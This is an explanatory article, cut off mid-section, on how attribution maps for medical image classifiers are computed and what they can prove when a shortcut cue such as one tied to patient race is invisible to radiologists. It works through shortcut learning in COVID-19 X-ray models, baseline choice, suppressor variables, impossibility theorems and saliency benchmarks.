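# Attributing medical image classifier predictions when the true shortcut is unknown

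## Why a cue that clinicians cannot see is hard to check

A medical image classifier is a neural network that takes an image, such as an X-ray or a CT scan, and returns a score for each label on a fixed list, usually of diseases. Researchers can also train such a network to predict a patient characteristic instead. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict whether patients had described themselves as Asian, Black or White. On chest X-rays, the predictions were nearly perfect and stayed accurate on images from hospitals outside the training data.

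Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, asked three board-certified radiologists, each with more than ten years of chest imaging experience, to judge sex, age group and race from 480 chest X-rays. They did fairly well on sex, much worse on age, and only slightly better than guessing on race. Three readers are a small sample. None had practised the task, so the result reflects what radiologists pick up in ordinary work rather than what a person could learn with training.

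A model that diagnoses disease receives the same pixels. If race is correlated with a diagnosis in its training data, the model could raise or lower its disease score using information that the supervising radiologist cannot see. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), the preprint of the race-recognition study, describes an extreme case in which a model would misclassify every Black patient and radiologists looking at the same images would be unable to tell. A hospital that records race could still catch such a model by comparing error rates between racial groups, but this would not reveal the cause of the errors.

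Yang and colleagues found that CheXzero, a diagnostic model trained on chest X-rays and their written reports, wrongly reported "no finding" more often in Black patients, women and patients aged 18 to 40. Gichoya and colleagues showed that networks can recognise race, and concluded from earlier reports that models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different outcomes by race. They did not measure any new disparities, and their experiments do not show that recognising race causes them. A disparity might instead come from uneven labels or from a different mix of diseases in each group.

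### The terms

Race in these studies means self-reported race. Gichoya and colleagues define it as a social, political and legal construct shaped by both how others see a person and how that person identifies. It is distinct from genetic ancestry, which varies more within racial groups than between them. They argue that the social category is also the right one for studying discrimination, because decision-makers almost never know a patient's genetic ancestry. The available labels are coarse. Gichoya and colleagues excluded Hispanic patients because datasets recorded them inconsistently, and Native American patients because there were too few. Some scholars object to race classifiers altogether. *When algorithms infer gender*, a 2025 review of algorithms that infer such categories from health data, reports their warning that the practice can revive the idea that race is a biological fact.

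Race, sex and age are protected attributes, meaning characteristics for which law or professional ethics restricts unequal treatment or regards it with suspicion.

The usual measure of how well a model predicts an attribute is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Pick one patient at random who has the label and one who does not, and let $s^{+}$ and $s^{-}$ be the model's scores for them. Then

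$$\text{AUC} = P(s^{+} > s^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s^{+} = s^{-}).$$

An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip, and an AUC of 1.0 means a perfect ranking. With three racial groups, each group gets its own AUC, which measures how well the model separates, for example, Black patients from everyone else. The chest X-ray models of Gichoya and colleagues scored between 0.91 and 0.99.

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about, so a model that relies on it fails when the association changes. *Shortcut learning in deep neural networks* (Geirhos et al., 2020) describes shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. A shortcut can rest on a real association. Alex DeGrave, a researcher at the University of Washington, gave its Allen School (2021) the example of a model that judges a patient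 to be elderly and infers COVID-19 because the disease is more common in older people.

A cue that doctors miss may be exactly what the model is meant to detect, rather than a shortcut. In MIT EECS's *Artificial intelligence predicts patients' race from their medical images*, a university account of the race study, the health researcher Ziad Obermeyer points to models trained on patients' own reports of pain. These models detected sources of knee pain in X-rays that radiologists had missed, disproportionately in Black patients.

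An attribution map gives each pixel or region of an image a score that is meant to measure how much it contributed to the model's output. Papers also call it a saliency map or a heat map, and print it as a coloured overlay on the X-ray. Checking a map requires ground truth, the independently known correct answer. For an attribution map, the ground truth is what the model relied on to make its prediction, which no dataset records. Gichoya and colleagues use the term differently, for the self-reported race label, which can confirm that a prediction was right but not what the model relied on to make it.

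### A shortcut that people could see and test

Researchers can sometimes discover that fact by experiment. Early in the pandemic, several groups published models that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such models and investigated what the models had learned.

All 112,120 negative training images came from one American hospital, while the 408 positive ones came from figures in scientific publications and from assorted websites. Any systematic difference between the two sources, medical or not, therefore separated positive from negative images perfectly. The models did well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in Spain. The gap remained when DeGrave and colleagues tried simpler networks,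 and when they relabelled the Spanish images so that only patients with visible signs of disease counted as positive. Spurious associations were therefore the best remaining explanation.

Attribution maps then suggested which associations the classifier had used. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, as they should, but they also highlighted laterality markers (letters technicians place on an X-ray to show left and right), arrows and other annotations, the image edges, the diaphragm and the shoulder region. Marker style differed between the two sources, and arrows and annotations appeared only in the images from publications and websites.

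A person could name and move each of these cues. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the laterality markers between a positive and a negative image and measured the change in the model's log odds of COVID-19. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Putting the positive image's marker on the negative image raised its log odds by 13.85, which multiplies the odds of disease by about a million. The reverse swap lowered the positive image's log odds by 5.63, which divides the odds by about 280. By their p-values, no random patch produced a larger drop in the positive image, and only four of the 1,000 produced a larger rise in the negative one. They also moved the shoulders of a negative image up to its top corners, where shoulders tended to sit in positive images, and the log odds rose by 6.57.

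These large effects in individual images show that the models could depend on markers and positioning, but they don't measure how much of the average prediction came from each. They do settle whether the map was right about the marker without relying on the map, because a person could understand the hypothesis it suggested and test it with the swap.

Even in this favourable case, some cues had no location. In 2023, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reported that positive and negative images in COVIDx, a widely available COVID-19 dataset, differed in overall sharpness and contrast. A model can use either one as a shortcut, but neither is an object in the picture, so a map that scores each pixel cannot mark it.

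### A highlighted region with nothing to recognise

Attribution maps have not produced a usable hypothesis about how classifiers predict race. Five radiologists examined maps for the race classifiers, and Gichoya and colleagues called that line of work "non-contributory" because no region consistently informed the predictions. Even if a map did single out a region, such as the top of the left lung, a radiologist would see nothing there but lung. She would have no marker to swap and would not know which property of the tissue or the image to change.

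In the clearest demonstration, *Beyond Human Perception* (2018), Yune, Lee and colleagues trained a network that identified sex correctly in 95.9% of 1,531 test X-rays of the hand. Two radiologists tried 50 images, all of which the model had classified correctly with full confidence, and got 58% and 46% right. The radiologists then studied labelled examples with heat maps, one reviewing 70 cases and the other 120. The maps tended to mark the joints at the base of the second and third metacarpals in women, and the joint between the two forearm bones at the wrist in men. The radiologists could find no pattern in those places that distinguished the sexes. When they retook the test on the same 50 images, they scored 58% and 42%.

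A test with two readers and 50 images cannot rule out a small gain from the maps, but the readers learned nothing they could use, even with the answers, the locations and plenty of examples. The network may have used a difference in those joints that is too subtle for people to see, or the method may have highlighted the wrong places. A viewer who cannot see the cue cannot tell which explanation is right.

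Good performance at new hospitals would not show that a diagnostic model ignores race, so researchers lose another check that worked for COVID-19. Testing at new hospitals exposed the COVID-19 models because some of their shortcuts, such as marker style, did not reliably go with the disease there. But DeGrave and colleagues found that the difference in patient positioning carried over to the Spanish images, and they warned that sex could do the same. Networks recognise a patient's sex well at new hospitals, so if the disease were consistently more common in one sex, a model could use sex as a shortcut and still pass an external test. The same warning applies to race, which networks also recognise at new hospitals.

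### Four questions about one model

People discussing these models often confuse four questions. Does the image contain information about race? Does the diagnostic model encode that information, meaning that its internal features contain it whether or not the output depends on it? Does the output rely on that information, so that changing it would change the diagnosis? What is the cue?

An invented pneumonia classifier shows how the answers can come apart. Suppose that two clinics supply its images. Clinic B has an older machine that produces flatter, lower-contrast X-rays, and more of its patients are Black. Clinic B also takes many routine images of healthy people, so pneumonia is rarer in its share of the training data. The network boils each X-ray down to two numbers: $h_1$, the amount of whitening in the lungs that pneumonia causes, and $h_2$, the loss of contrast, which is 0 at clinic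 A and 2 at clinic B. It then computes

$$p = \sigma(2h_1 - w\,h_2),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and $w$ is a weight that the network learned.

The image contains information about race, since contrast predicts it better than chance. For real chest X-rays the race classifiers have settled this question.

The model also encodes the information, because $h_2$ carries it. A network whose early layers cancelled out differences in contrast would have no $h_2$, even if it received the same images. Researchers usually test for encoding by training a probe, a simple classifier, on the model's frozen internal features. Banerjee and colleagues' probe reached an AUC of 0.86 at identifying Black patients from the features of a real disease-detection model. Yang and colleagues got 0.78 from CheXzero, which had never received race labels.

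Reliance depends on $w$. For a patient with pneumonia and $h_1 = 1$, the model returns a probability of 0.88 at either clinic if $w = 0$. If $w = 0.5$, it returns 0.88 at clinic A and 0.73 at clinic B, so with an alarm threshold of 0.8 it misses the pneumonia at clinic B. A probe would give the same result for both versions because it uses only $h_1$ and $h_2$, not $w$. A high probe AUC therefore cannot by itself show that a diagnosis depends on race. It may not even show that the model learned to encode race from its diagnostic task. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) describes diagnostic models that encoded race about as strongly as a network trained only on ImageNet, a database of everyday photographs.

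The cue in the invented case is contrast, so a White patient at clinic B also gets the lowered score, and a Black patient at clinic A does not. Here, "the model relies on race" is shorthand for saying that it relies on something associated with race, and the remedy depends on what that is. Standardising the contrast would repair this classifier but not one that used a difference in anatomy.

The cue that real race classifiers use is still poorly understood. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers on the race study, said that the team "could not come anywhere close to identifying a good proxy for this task". *RadDiff* (2026) describes in words how two sets of X-rays differ. When applied to X-rays of White and Asian patients whose race a classifier had predicted with high confidence, it found differences such as how often the images looked normal. The paper concludes that non-biological confounders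 largely drive the predictions. That is plausible, but a difference found this way is only a candidate, because the classifier may rely on something else that differs between the same sets.

In the invented classifier, anyone can read off $w$ and knows what $h_2$ means. A real network like the one DeGrave and colleagues used has 1,024 unlabelled features at that stage, and a researcher may well use an attribution map to find out what they respond to. For the version with $w = 0$, a good map would highlight the lungs. For the version with $w = 0.5$, it could highlight the lungs again, because they fill much of the picture and their contrast counts along with the rest. Any radiologist would see a problem if the map highlighted a laterality marker outside the lungs, but highlighted lungs suggest that the model is working as it should.

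## How attribution methods score image regions, and what the scores can prove

An attribution method computes its map from a trained classifier and a single image. The image is $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$, where $x_i$ is the brightness of pixel $i$. The output of interest, $f(x)$, is usually the network's raw score for one label, before the network converts its scores into probabilities. Some methods use the slopes of $f$, and others use the values of $f$ on altered images.

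### Scores from slopes

The simplest score is the input gradient,

$$G_i(x) = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i},$$

which is the rate at which the output changes when pixel $i$ gets slightly brighter and every other pixel stays the same. One backward pass through the network, the same computation that training uses, gives this number for all pixels at once. Printed maps often show its size and drop its sign.

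Gradient maps tend to look speckled. *SmoothGrad* (2017) introduced a simple remedy: add random noise to the image, compute the gradient, repeat with fresh noise, and average the $m$ results:

$$\text{SG}_i(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} G_i(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

According to the survey *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), maps were sharper when $\sigma$ was 10% to 20% of the range between the darkest and brightest pixels. But the averaged map describes how the model behaves on noisy copies of the image. Noise at that level could obscure a faint texture, and the map might then miss the model's use of that texture in the clean image.

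Integrated gradients collect slopes along a whole route. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, start from a baseline image $x'$, a reference input that stands for absent information. They blend it step by step into the real image, compute the gradient at every step, average these gradients, and multiply each pixel's average by that pixel's difference from the baseline:

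$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

Between 20 and 300 steps are enough in practice. The scores have a property called completeness, which means that they add up to the difference in output between the image and the baseline:

$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i(x) = f(x) - f(x').$$

Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, works on a coarser grid inside the network. A convolutional network turns an image into a stack of feature maps, which are small grids whose cells record how strongly some learned pattern appears in each part of the image. Let $A^k_{uv}$ be the value of map $k$ at cell $(u,v)$ in the last such layer, with $Z$ cells per map. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over each map to get a weight for it, adds up the weighted maps, and sets negative totals to zero:

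$$a_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{uv}}, \qquad L_{uv} = \max\Big(0, \sum_k a_k A^k_{uv}\Big).$$

The software then stretches the grid to the size of the image. A common network design reduces an image of 224 by 224 pixels to a grid of 7 by 7, so each cell represents a square 32 pixels wide, though its value depends on a larger area. If a patch of colour over the left lung looks smooth, the stretching made it so, not anything in the X-ray.

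### Scores from altered images

Occlusion replaces a region $R$ with baseline values, runs the model again, and records how far the output falls:

$$O_R(x) = f(x) - f(x_{R \to x'}).$$

Repeating this with the covered square in every position produces a map. The method requires one run of the model per position and no access to the network's internals.

Occlusion removes each region from an otherwise complete image. Shapley values, which come from game theory, average over every possible state of the rest of the image. Put the regions in a random order, start from an image with none of them, and add them one by one. Region $i$'s contribution is the change in output when it arrives, and its Shapley value is the average contribution over all orders. If $N$ is the set of all $n$ regions and $v(S)$ is the output when only the regions in the set $S$ are present, then

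$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

Nine regions have 512 subsets, few enough for a computer to evaluate them all. If each pixel in a 100 by 100 image is its own region, there are 10,000! orders, which is too many to evaluate. Programs therefore group pixels into larger regions and sample the orders. SHAP is the best-known family of such approximations.

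A network cannot accept an image with missing regions, so computing $v(S)$ requires choosing what to fill them with. The fill can be a fixed baseline, values from other images, or values that are plausible given the regions still visible. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, points out that the last two options agree only when the features are statistically independent, and neighbouring pixels never are. Its main conclusion is that every method of this kind depends on such choices and that a study should report them along with its heat map.

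Even with the same baseline, two reasonable methods can disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$, where the output rises from 0 at the baseline $(0,0)$ to 1 at the input $(1,3)$. Integrated gradients give $x_1$ all the credit because it is the smaller value along the straight line from baseline to input. Shapley values give each feature ½ because the output rises only when both features change from their baseline values. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

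### Nine patches that carry the same cue

A cue that appears all over an image exposes a larger disagreement. Suppose an image consists of nine patches. Each has the value 1 because each contains the cue, the baseline is 0, and the model computes

$$f(x) = \min(1,\; x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_9).$$

The sum is 9, so the output is 1. A small change to any patch leaves the sum far above 1, so every gradient is 0. SmoothGrad does not help, because with noise of 0.2 on each patch, the sum would have to fall by more than 13 standard deviations to change the output. Occluding one patch lowers the sum to 8, but the output stays at 1 until all nine are occluded.

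Integrated gradients follow a path along which all nine patches brighten together and their sum is $9\alpha$. The slope for each patch is 1 while $\alpha < 1/9$ and 0 afterwards, so each patch scores $1 \times 1/9 = 1/9$. The Shapley values are the same, because in any order the first patch added raises the output from 0 to 1 and the other eight add nothing. Each patch comes first in one ninth of the orders, so its Shapley value is 1/9.

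A model that averages the nine patches also returns 1 for this image, but it behaves differently when part of the image is missing. The comparison below shows the scores for one patch and treats the patches as a single feature map for Grad-CAM.

| Method | Model with $\min(1, \text{sum})$ | Model that averages the patches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input gradient | 0 | 1/9 |
| SmoothGrad | 0 | 1/9 |
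| Grad-CAM | 0 | 1/9 |
| Occlusion of one patch | 0 | 1/9 |
| Integrated gradients | 1/9 | 1/9 |
| Shapley value | 1/9 | 1/9 |

All of these scores are correct. The zeros mean that no single patch matters while the others are there, but a researcher who slid a small grey square across the image could easily conclude, wrongly, that the model ignores the patches. The scores of 1/9 divide up the difference between the model's output on the image and its output on a blank one, but they are the same for a model with eight spare copies of its cue and a model with none. A researcher can tell these two models apart by computing both an occlusion map and an integrated-gradients map.

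This matters for invisible cues because a difference in machine settings or bone density could easily affect most of an X-ray at once.

### What "absent" means in an X-ray

Integrated gradients, occlusion and Shapley values all need a value to represent missing information. For photographs of objects, Sundararajan and colleagues use a black image, for which a network's score is usually close to zero. In a radiograph, however, a dark region can itself be the finding, because air stops few X-rays and appears dark. In a pneumothorax, for example, air collects between the lung and the chest wall and appears as a dark area without the usual lung markings.

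Integrated gradients with a black baseline gives black pixels a score of zero, even when their darkness affects the prediction, because the formula multiplies by $(x_i - x_i')$. Suppose a pixel inside the air pocket has $x_i = 0$, and the slope of the output with respect to it is $-5$ along the whole path, so that darkness there raises the output for disease. The pixel scores $(0 - 0) \times (-5) = 0$ with a black baseline and $(0 - 0.5) \times (-5) = 2.5$ with a mid-grey baseline of 0.5. Occlusion with a black square has the same flaw, because covering black pixels with black leaves the image unchanged.

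Other simple baselines also have drawbacks. A white baseline hides whatever is white, such as dense bone or metal. Random noise is unlike the images the network was trained on, so the slopes along the route may be meaningless. In *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025) propose a stricter standard for medical images. The baseline should get a neutral score from the classifier, look like a plausible medical image, and stay close to the patient's own image. To meet this standard, they use a counterfactual image, here a generated healthy version of the same scan.

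They tested disease classifiers on chest X-rays, brain MRI scans and recordings of pressure in the oesophagus, and measured the share of total attribution that fell outside the area the dataset marks as diseased. On chest X-rays, this share was 92% with a black baseline and 85% with the better type of generated baseline. It fell from 65% to 60% on brain MRI, and from 85% to 72% on the pressure recordings. Expected gradients, a variant that averages over baselines drawn from the training images, also gave 92% on chest X-rays.

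The baseline matters, but this method measures agreement with the annotated disease, which may differ from what the model used. If a classifier relied on a laterality marker, a correct map would put its highest score outside the lungs and do poorly on this measure. Geiger and colleagues encountered this problem when they deleted all attribution outside the diseased area, then removed pixels from the images in order of the remaining scores. If the trimmed map had accurately described the model, the classifier's confidence should have dropped quickly, but it did not. They could not tell whether the classifier was using information elsewhere in the image or removing pixels had produced images too strange for it to handle.

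Choosing a baseline is harder for protected attributes such as sex and race, because they have no absent state. A disease classifier can use a healthy version of the same chest as its baseline, but a sex classifier would need a chest of the other sex. The map would then divide up the difference in output between those two chests, and choosing a different comparison chest could change the map.

### The same map from brightness and from texture

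Even with a good baseline, the map attaches its scores to places. Suppose that each of the nine patches now contains two pixels, $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0$, so that the image has fine stripes. Compare a model that responds to brightness with one that responds to texture:

$$f_{\text{bright}} = \frac{1}{9}\sum_{\text{patches}} (a + b), \qquad f_{\text{texture}} = \frac{1}{9}\sum_{\text{patches}} |a - b|.$$

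Both models return 0.6. Along the path from a black baseline, $a$ rises from 0 to 0.6 and $b$ stays at 0. The slope with respect to $a$ is 1/9 in both models, so integrated gradients give every $a$ pixel a score of $0.6/9 \approx 0.067$ and every $b$ pixel 0. Shapley values are the same. The two maps are therefore identical, with scores spread evenly over all nine patches. The raw gradients do differ at $b$, where the slope is $+1/9$ in the brightness model and $-1/9$ in the texture model, but a map that shows only magnitudes hides this difference. A mid-grey baseline would also separate the two models, though a researcher would need to know what each hypothesis predicts to interpret the difference.

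Changing the image distinguishes the two models. Adding 0.2 to every pixel raises the brightness model's output from 0.6 to 1.0 but leaves the texture model's at 0.6. Replacing both pixels in each patch with their average of 0.3 leaves the brightness model's output at 0.6 but reduces the texture model's to 0. An even attribution map shows that the cue is spread across the whole image, but not whether the cue is brightness or texture.

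### Attribution over frequencies and wavelets

One reply is to score something other than pixels. In the striped image, replace each pair of pixels with their mean and half their difference:

$$m = \frac{a + b}{2}, \qquad t = \frac{a - b}{2}.$$

No information is lost, since $a = m + t$ and $b = m - t$. Each patch now contributes $2m/9$ to the brightness model and $2|t|/9$ to the texture model. The two models had identical maps in pixels, but integrated gradients applied to $m$ and $t$, with both starting at 0, assigns all the credit to $m$ for the brightness model and to $t$ for the texture model.

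Up to scaling, this pair is the simplest case of a wavelet transform. A wavelet transform rewrites an image as a list of coefficients, each recording how much detail of a certain size is present at a certain place. A Fourier transform instead describes the image as a sum of waves that cross the whole picture, so its coefficients have a frequency but no location. "Frequency" here means how finely the brightness varies across the image. Sharp edges and grain are high frequencies, and the broad shading of the chest is a low one.

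*One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) applies gradient methods to wavelets. Let $z = \mathcal{W}(x)$ be the coefficients of the image. The transform has an inverse, so the chain rule gives the slope of the output with respect to each coefficient:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial z} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x} \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{W}^{-1}(z)}{\partial z}.$$

SmoothGrad and integrated gradients can be applied with little change. *Assessment of the Reliablity of a Model's Decision* (2023) uses the altered-image approach instead. It masks groups of coefficients in many combinations, transforms each result back into an image, runs the classifier on it, and estimates each group's importance from how the output varies. The resulting map shows scale as well as location, for example "fine detail, upper left".

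Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution for Diverse Modalities and Models*, argue that frequencies also solve the baseline problem, because a wave with zero power is absent from the image, whereas a black pixel is still part of it. This argument is more convincing for fine detail than for average brightness, where zero power again means black. Removing fine detail also blurs an X-ray, and a network may never have seen blurred X-rays. The reported gains come from tests on everyday photographs, in ImageNet and CIFAR-10, so they are not evidence about radiographs.

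For the COVID-19 dataset whose positive and negative images differed in overall sharpness, a map of this kind could at least represent the shortcut as a high score for fine detail across the whole image. Overall contrast is harder to represent, because raising it multiplies the coefficients at every scale except the average brightness. A model that depended on contrast could therefore produce a map spread over all the scales, which is the same problem as the even map of the nine patches, with scales in place of patches. A high score for one scale wouldn't identify a cue either, because fine detail in a chest X-ray includes the grain of the bone, noise from the detector and the effects of sharpening software. But it does suggest an easy experiment, which is to filter that band of frequencies out of the X-ray and run the classifier again.

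### Credit for a feature that carries no information

The maps discussed so far have been accurate but hard to interpret. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) raise a different objection in *Explainable AI needs formalization*: a method can give a high score to a feature that carries no information about the target.

Let $z$ be $+1$ for a patient with the disease and $-1$ for one without it, and let $d$ be a disturbance unrelated to the disease. The model receives two features:

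$$x_1 = z + d, \qquad x_2 = d.$$

The second feature, $x_2$, contains no information about the disease, so a classifier that had only $x_2$ would do no better than chance. The best model still uses it, because $x_1 - x_2 = z$ recovers the answer exactly. Statisticians call $x_2$ a suppressor variable, one that improves a prediction by cancelling noise in another feature.

A healthy patient with $z = -1$ and $d = 2$ has $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 2$ and an output of $-1$. The gradient is $(1, -1)$, which gives the two features weights of equal size. Integrated gradients from a baseline of zero give $x_1$ a score of 1 and $x_2$ a score of $-2$, so the uninformative feature gets the larger share. Occluding $x_2$ changes the output from $-1$ to $+1$, which reverses the diagnosis. The imbalance can grow without limit. For example, if $x_2$ recorded the disturbance at a third of its strength, the best model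 would be $x_1 - 3x_2$.

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023; XAI means explainable AI) analyzed a more general version with Gaussian noise. Gradients, integrated gradients, the usual forms of SHAP and counterfactual explanations all assigned importance to the suppressor. Pixel flipping, which removes features and measures the loss of accuracy, did too. Researchers often use pixel flipping to check whether a map is right, but it confirms a map that highlights the suppressor, because removing $x_2$ does make the model worse.

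*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) gives a medical example that is close to the shortcut problem. A disease marker has a different normal level in men and women, and a model that knows the patient's sex can subtract that level and diagnose the disease more accurately. We can treat $d$ as the sex-specific level and $x_2$ as a part of the image that reveals sex. The model uses that part to remove the effect of sex from its diagnosis, but an attribution map would highlight it, and an auditor might conclude that the model had taken a shortcut. If the same patient had been of the other sex, with $d = 0$ instead of 2, then $x_1$ would have been $-1$, $x_2$ would have been 0, and the output would still have been $-1$.

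The map accurately describes $f$ here, because changing $x_2$ alone changes the output, so the model does rely on that input. Haufe and colleagues object to taking a high score to mean that a feature is associated with the disease. No method that uses only $f$ can justify that inference, because the same weights $(1, -1)$ would have another meaning if $x_1$ and $x_2$ were independent pieces of evidence, and the information needed to distinguish the two cases is in the training data.

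Some methods do use the data. The pattern method (Haufe et al., 2014) scores a feature by its covariance with the model's output. In the example the output equals $z$, so $x_1$ gets a score of 1 and $x_2$ gets 0, as it should on this view. But if a third feature is an exact copy of $z$ that the model ignores, its covariance with the output is also 1, so it gets the same credit as $x_1$ although changing it would not affect the output. An audit for shortcuts has to establish both association and reliance, because methods that measure only association will credit unused features, and methods that measure only the model's response will credit suppressors.

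A suppressor can also cause harm. Suppose the marker at a new hospital contains only half the old sex difference, so that $x_1 = z + 0.5d$. The model still subtracts all of $d$, which worked in the training data but now gives $z - 0.5d$, an output with an error that depends on sex. For a patient with the disease and $d = 2$, the output is 0, which is on the decision boundary.

These results come from linear models with two features. They prove that the methods can assign importance to an uninformative feature, but not that this happens often in networks trained on X-rays. Haufe and colleagues suggest that lighting is a likely suppressor in photographs, and exposure could be one in radiographs.

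### What complete scores cannot settle

Sundararajan and colleagues had no correct map to compare against, so they defended integrated gradients by listing properties that a sensible method should have. These include completeness, a score of zero for any feature that has no effect on the output, and the same scores for any two networks that give the same output for every input. They showed that integrated gradients have these properties and that the raw gradient violates one they consider essential, which is that when an image and its baseline differ in a single feature and get different outputs, that feature should have a non-zero score. Haufe and colleagues accept such properties as sanity checks but deny that they establish correctness.

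*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves, under three assumptions, that two of the properties can do harm when a user wants to know how the model behaves near a particular image.

- The method is complete and linear. Linear means that when a model adds up separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score that its own function would give it.
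- The class of possible models is moderately rich. It has to contain functions that bend enough between the baseline and the image, and neural networks meet this condition easily.
- The baseline, or the set of baselines, does not lie entirely in the immediate neighbourhood of the image.

Now take a yes-or-no question about the model's behaviour near the image, such as whether the output rises when a feature increases slightly. A test is any rule that turns the attribution scores into an answer. Its sensitivity is the probability that it correctly answers yes, taken for the least favourable model for which yes is true. Its specificity is the same for no. The theorem concludes that

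$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1.$$

A coin flip that gives "yes" with probability $q$, regardless of the model, has sensitivity $q$ and specificity $1 - q$, so it reaches the limit without using the scores.

A one-feature example shows why a score that satisfies completeness cannot establish whether a small increase in a feature would raise or lower the model's output. Let $t$ be the overall brightness of an image, with $t = 0$ at the baseline and $t = 0.5$ in the actual image. Model A returns $t$. Model B rises from 0 with a slope of 1.5 until $t = 0.4$, where it returns 0.6, and then falls with a slope of $-1$, so it returns 0.5 at $t = 0.5$. Both outputs rise from 0 at the baseline to 0.5 at the image, so completeness requires a score of 0.5 for both models. But brightening the image slightly raises A's output and lowers B's. Any rule that predicts this direction from the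 score alone must give the same answer for both models, so it is wrong about one of them. By linearity, the argument extends to images with many features.

The theorem limits what a user can infer from the scores of a method that satisfies completeness and linearity. Integrated gradients satisfy both without contradiction, so Sarpong and Commey are not quite right to summarise the theorem as a proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

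Despite the theorem, the scores still divide up the difference in output between the image and the baseline, which is enough for a user who wants only that. The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers the worst case over all models in the class. Networks trained on real X-rays might be better behaved, but someone would have to show this, and Bilodeau and colleagues also found results close to random guessing in their own image experiments. The theorem does not apply to the raw gradient, because the raw gradient is not complete. In the example, the gradient is $+1$ for A and $-1$ for B, which correctly describes the effect of a tiny change, but the nine patches show what it misses when the change is large.

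Another possible solution is to score groups of features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that when one group of features is correlated, separate scores for each feature can fail even on very simple functions, while scores for whole groups can succeed. In the nine-patch example, occluding all nine patches together reveals an effect of 1 that doesn't appear when only one is occluded. When the cue is invisible, however, it is hard to know which pixels belong in the group.

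Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question first and then running the model on inputs chosen to answer it. For example, evaluating both models at $t = 0.52$ shows whether slightly more brightness raises the output. Model A returns 0.52 and model B returns 0.48. The limit does not apply to this test because the test measures the behaviour directly instead of inferring it from a score. Sarpong and Commey consider it usually ill-posed to ask which of two conflicting maps is correct, but a question as specific as the one about brightness has a correct answer, and a map can be checked against it.

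The same approach works for the invented pneumonia classifier that uses lung whitening and contrast. The test is whether reducing a clinic A X-ray to clinic B's contrast lowers the predicted probability of pneumonia by more than 0.1. It does for the version with $w = 0.5$, but not for the version with $w = 0$, which does not use contrast. Testing one image takes two runs of the model. Testing about 400 randomly chosen images gives the proportion of a hospital's patients for whom the drop exceeds 0.1, to within roughly five percentage points.

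A direct test like this requires naming the property and changing it without disturbing much else. One line of code can do this for contrast, but it is not yet possible for whatever cue the race classifiers use.

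## Tests in which the correct explanation is known

When the cue is unknown, nobody can check whether an attribution map is correct, but researchers can test the method that produced it on an easier case where they know the correct explanation. In medical imaging, they usually compare the map with a radiologist's outline of the disease. A stricter test is to compare it with a cue that the researchers planted in the training images. The models in these tests diagnose chest disease, estimate the maturity of a child's bones, grade knee arthritis, or classify dog breeds and simple shapes, and none of them predicts race or sex.

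### Maps scored against radiologists' outlines

Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, compared seven methods, including Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and occlusion, on classifiers for ten findings in chest X-rays. Two radiologists outlined each finding to provide the answer key. A separate group of radiologists outlined the same findings, to show how closely people agree. A brightness cut-off then turned each map into an outline as well. The overlap of two outlines $A$ and $B$ is their intersection over union,

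$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|},$$

which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for none. The hit rate is more lenient, because it only asks how often the highest-scoring pixel lands inside the answer key. One map in the paper overlaps a pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) by only 0.078 and still counts as a hit.

Grad-CAM did best, but its average overlap was 26.6% below the radiologists' and its hit rate was 29.4% below theirs. It did worst on lung lesions, which are small, and had better overlap than the radiologists on two findings that affect larger areas of lung. Grad-CAM's map is a grid of 14 by 14 cells, which can't trace a small lesion when stretched over an image 2,000 pixels wide, so coarseness may explain part of the gap. Accurate classification did not guarantee a good map. The classifier detected tubes and other support devices with an AUC of 0.969, but Grad-CAM's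 peak landed on them only 36% of the time.

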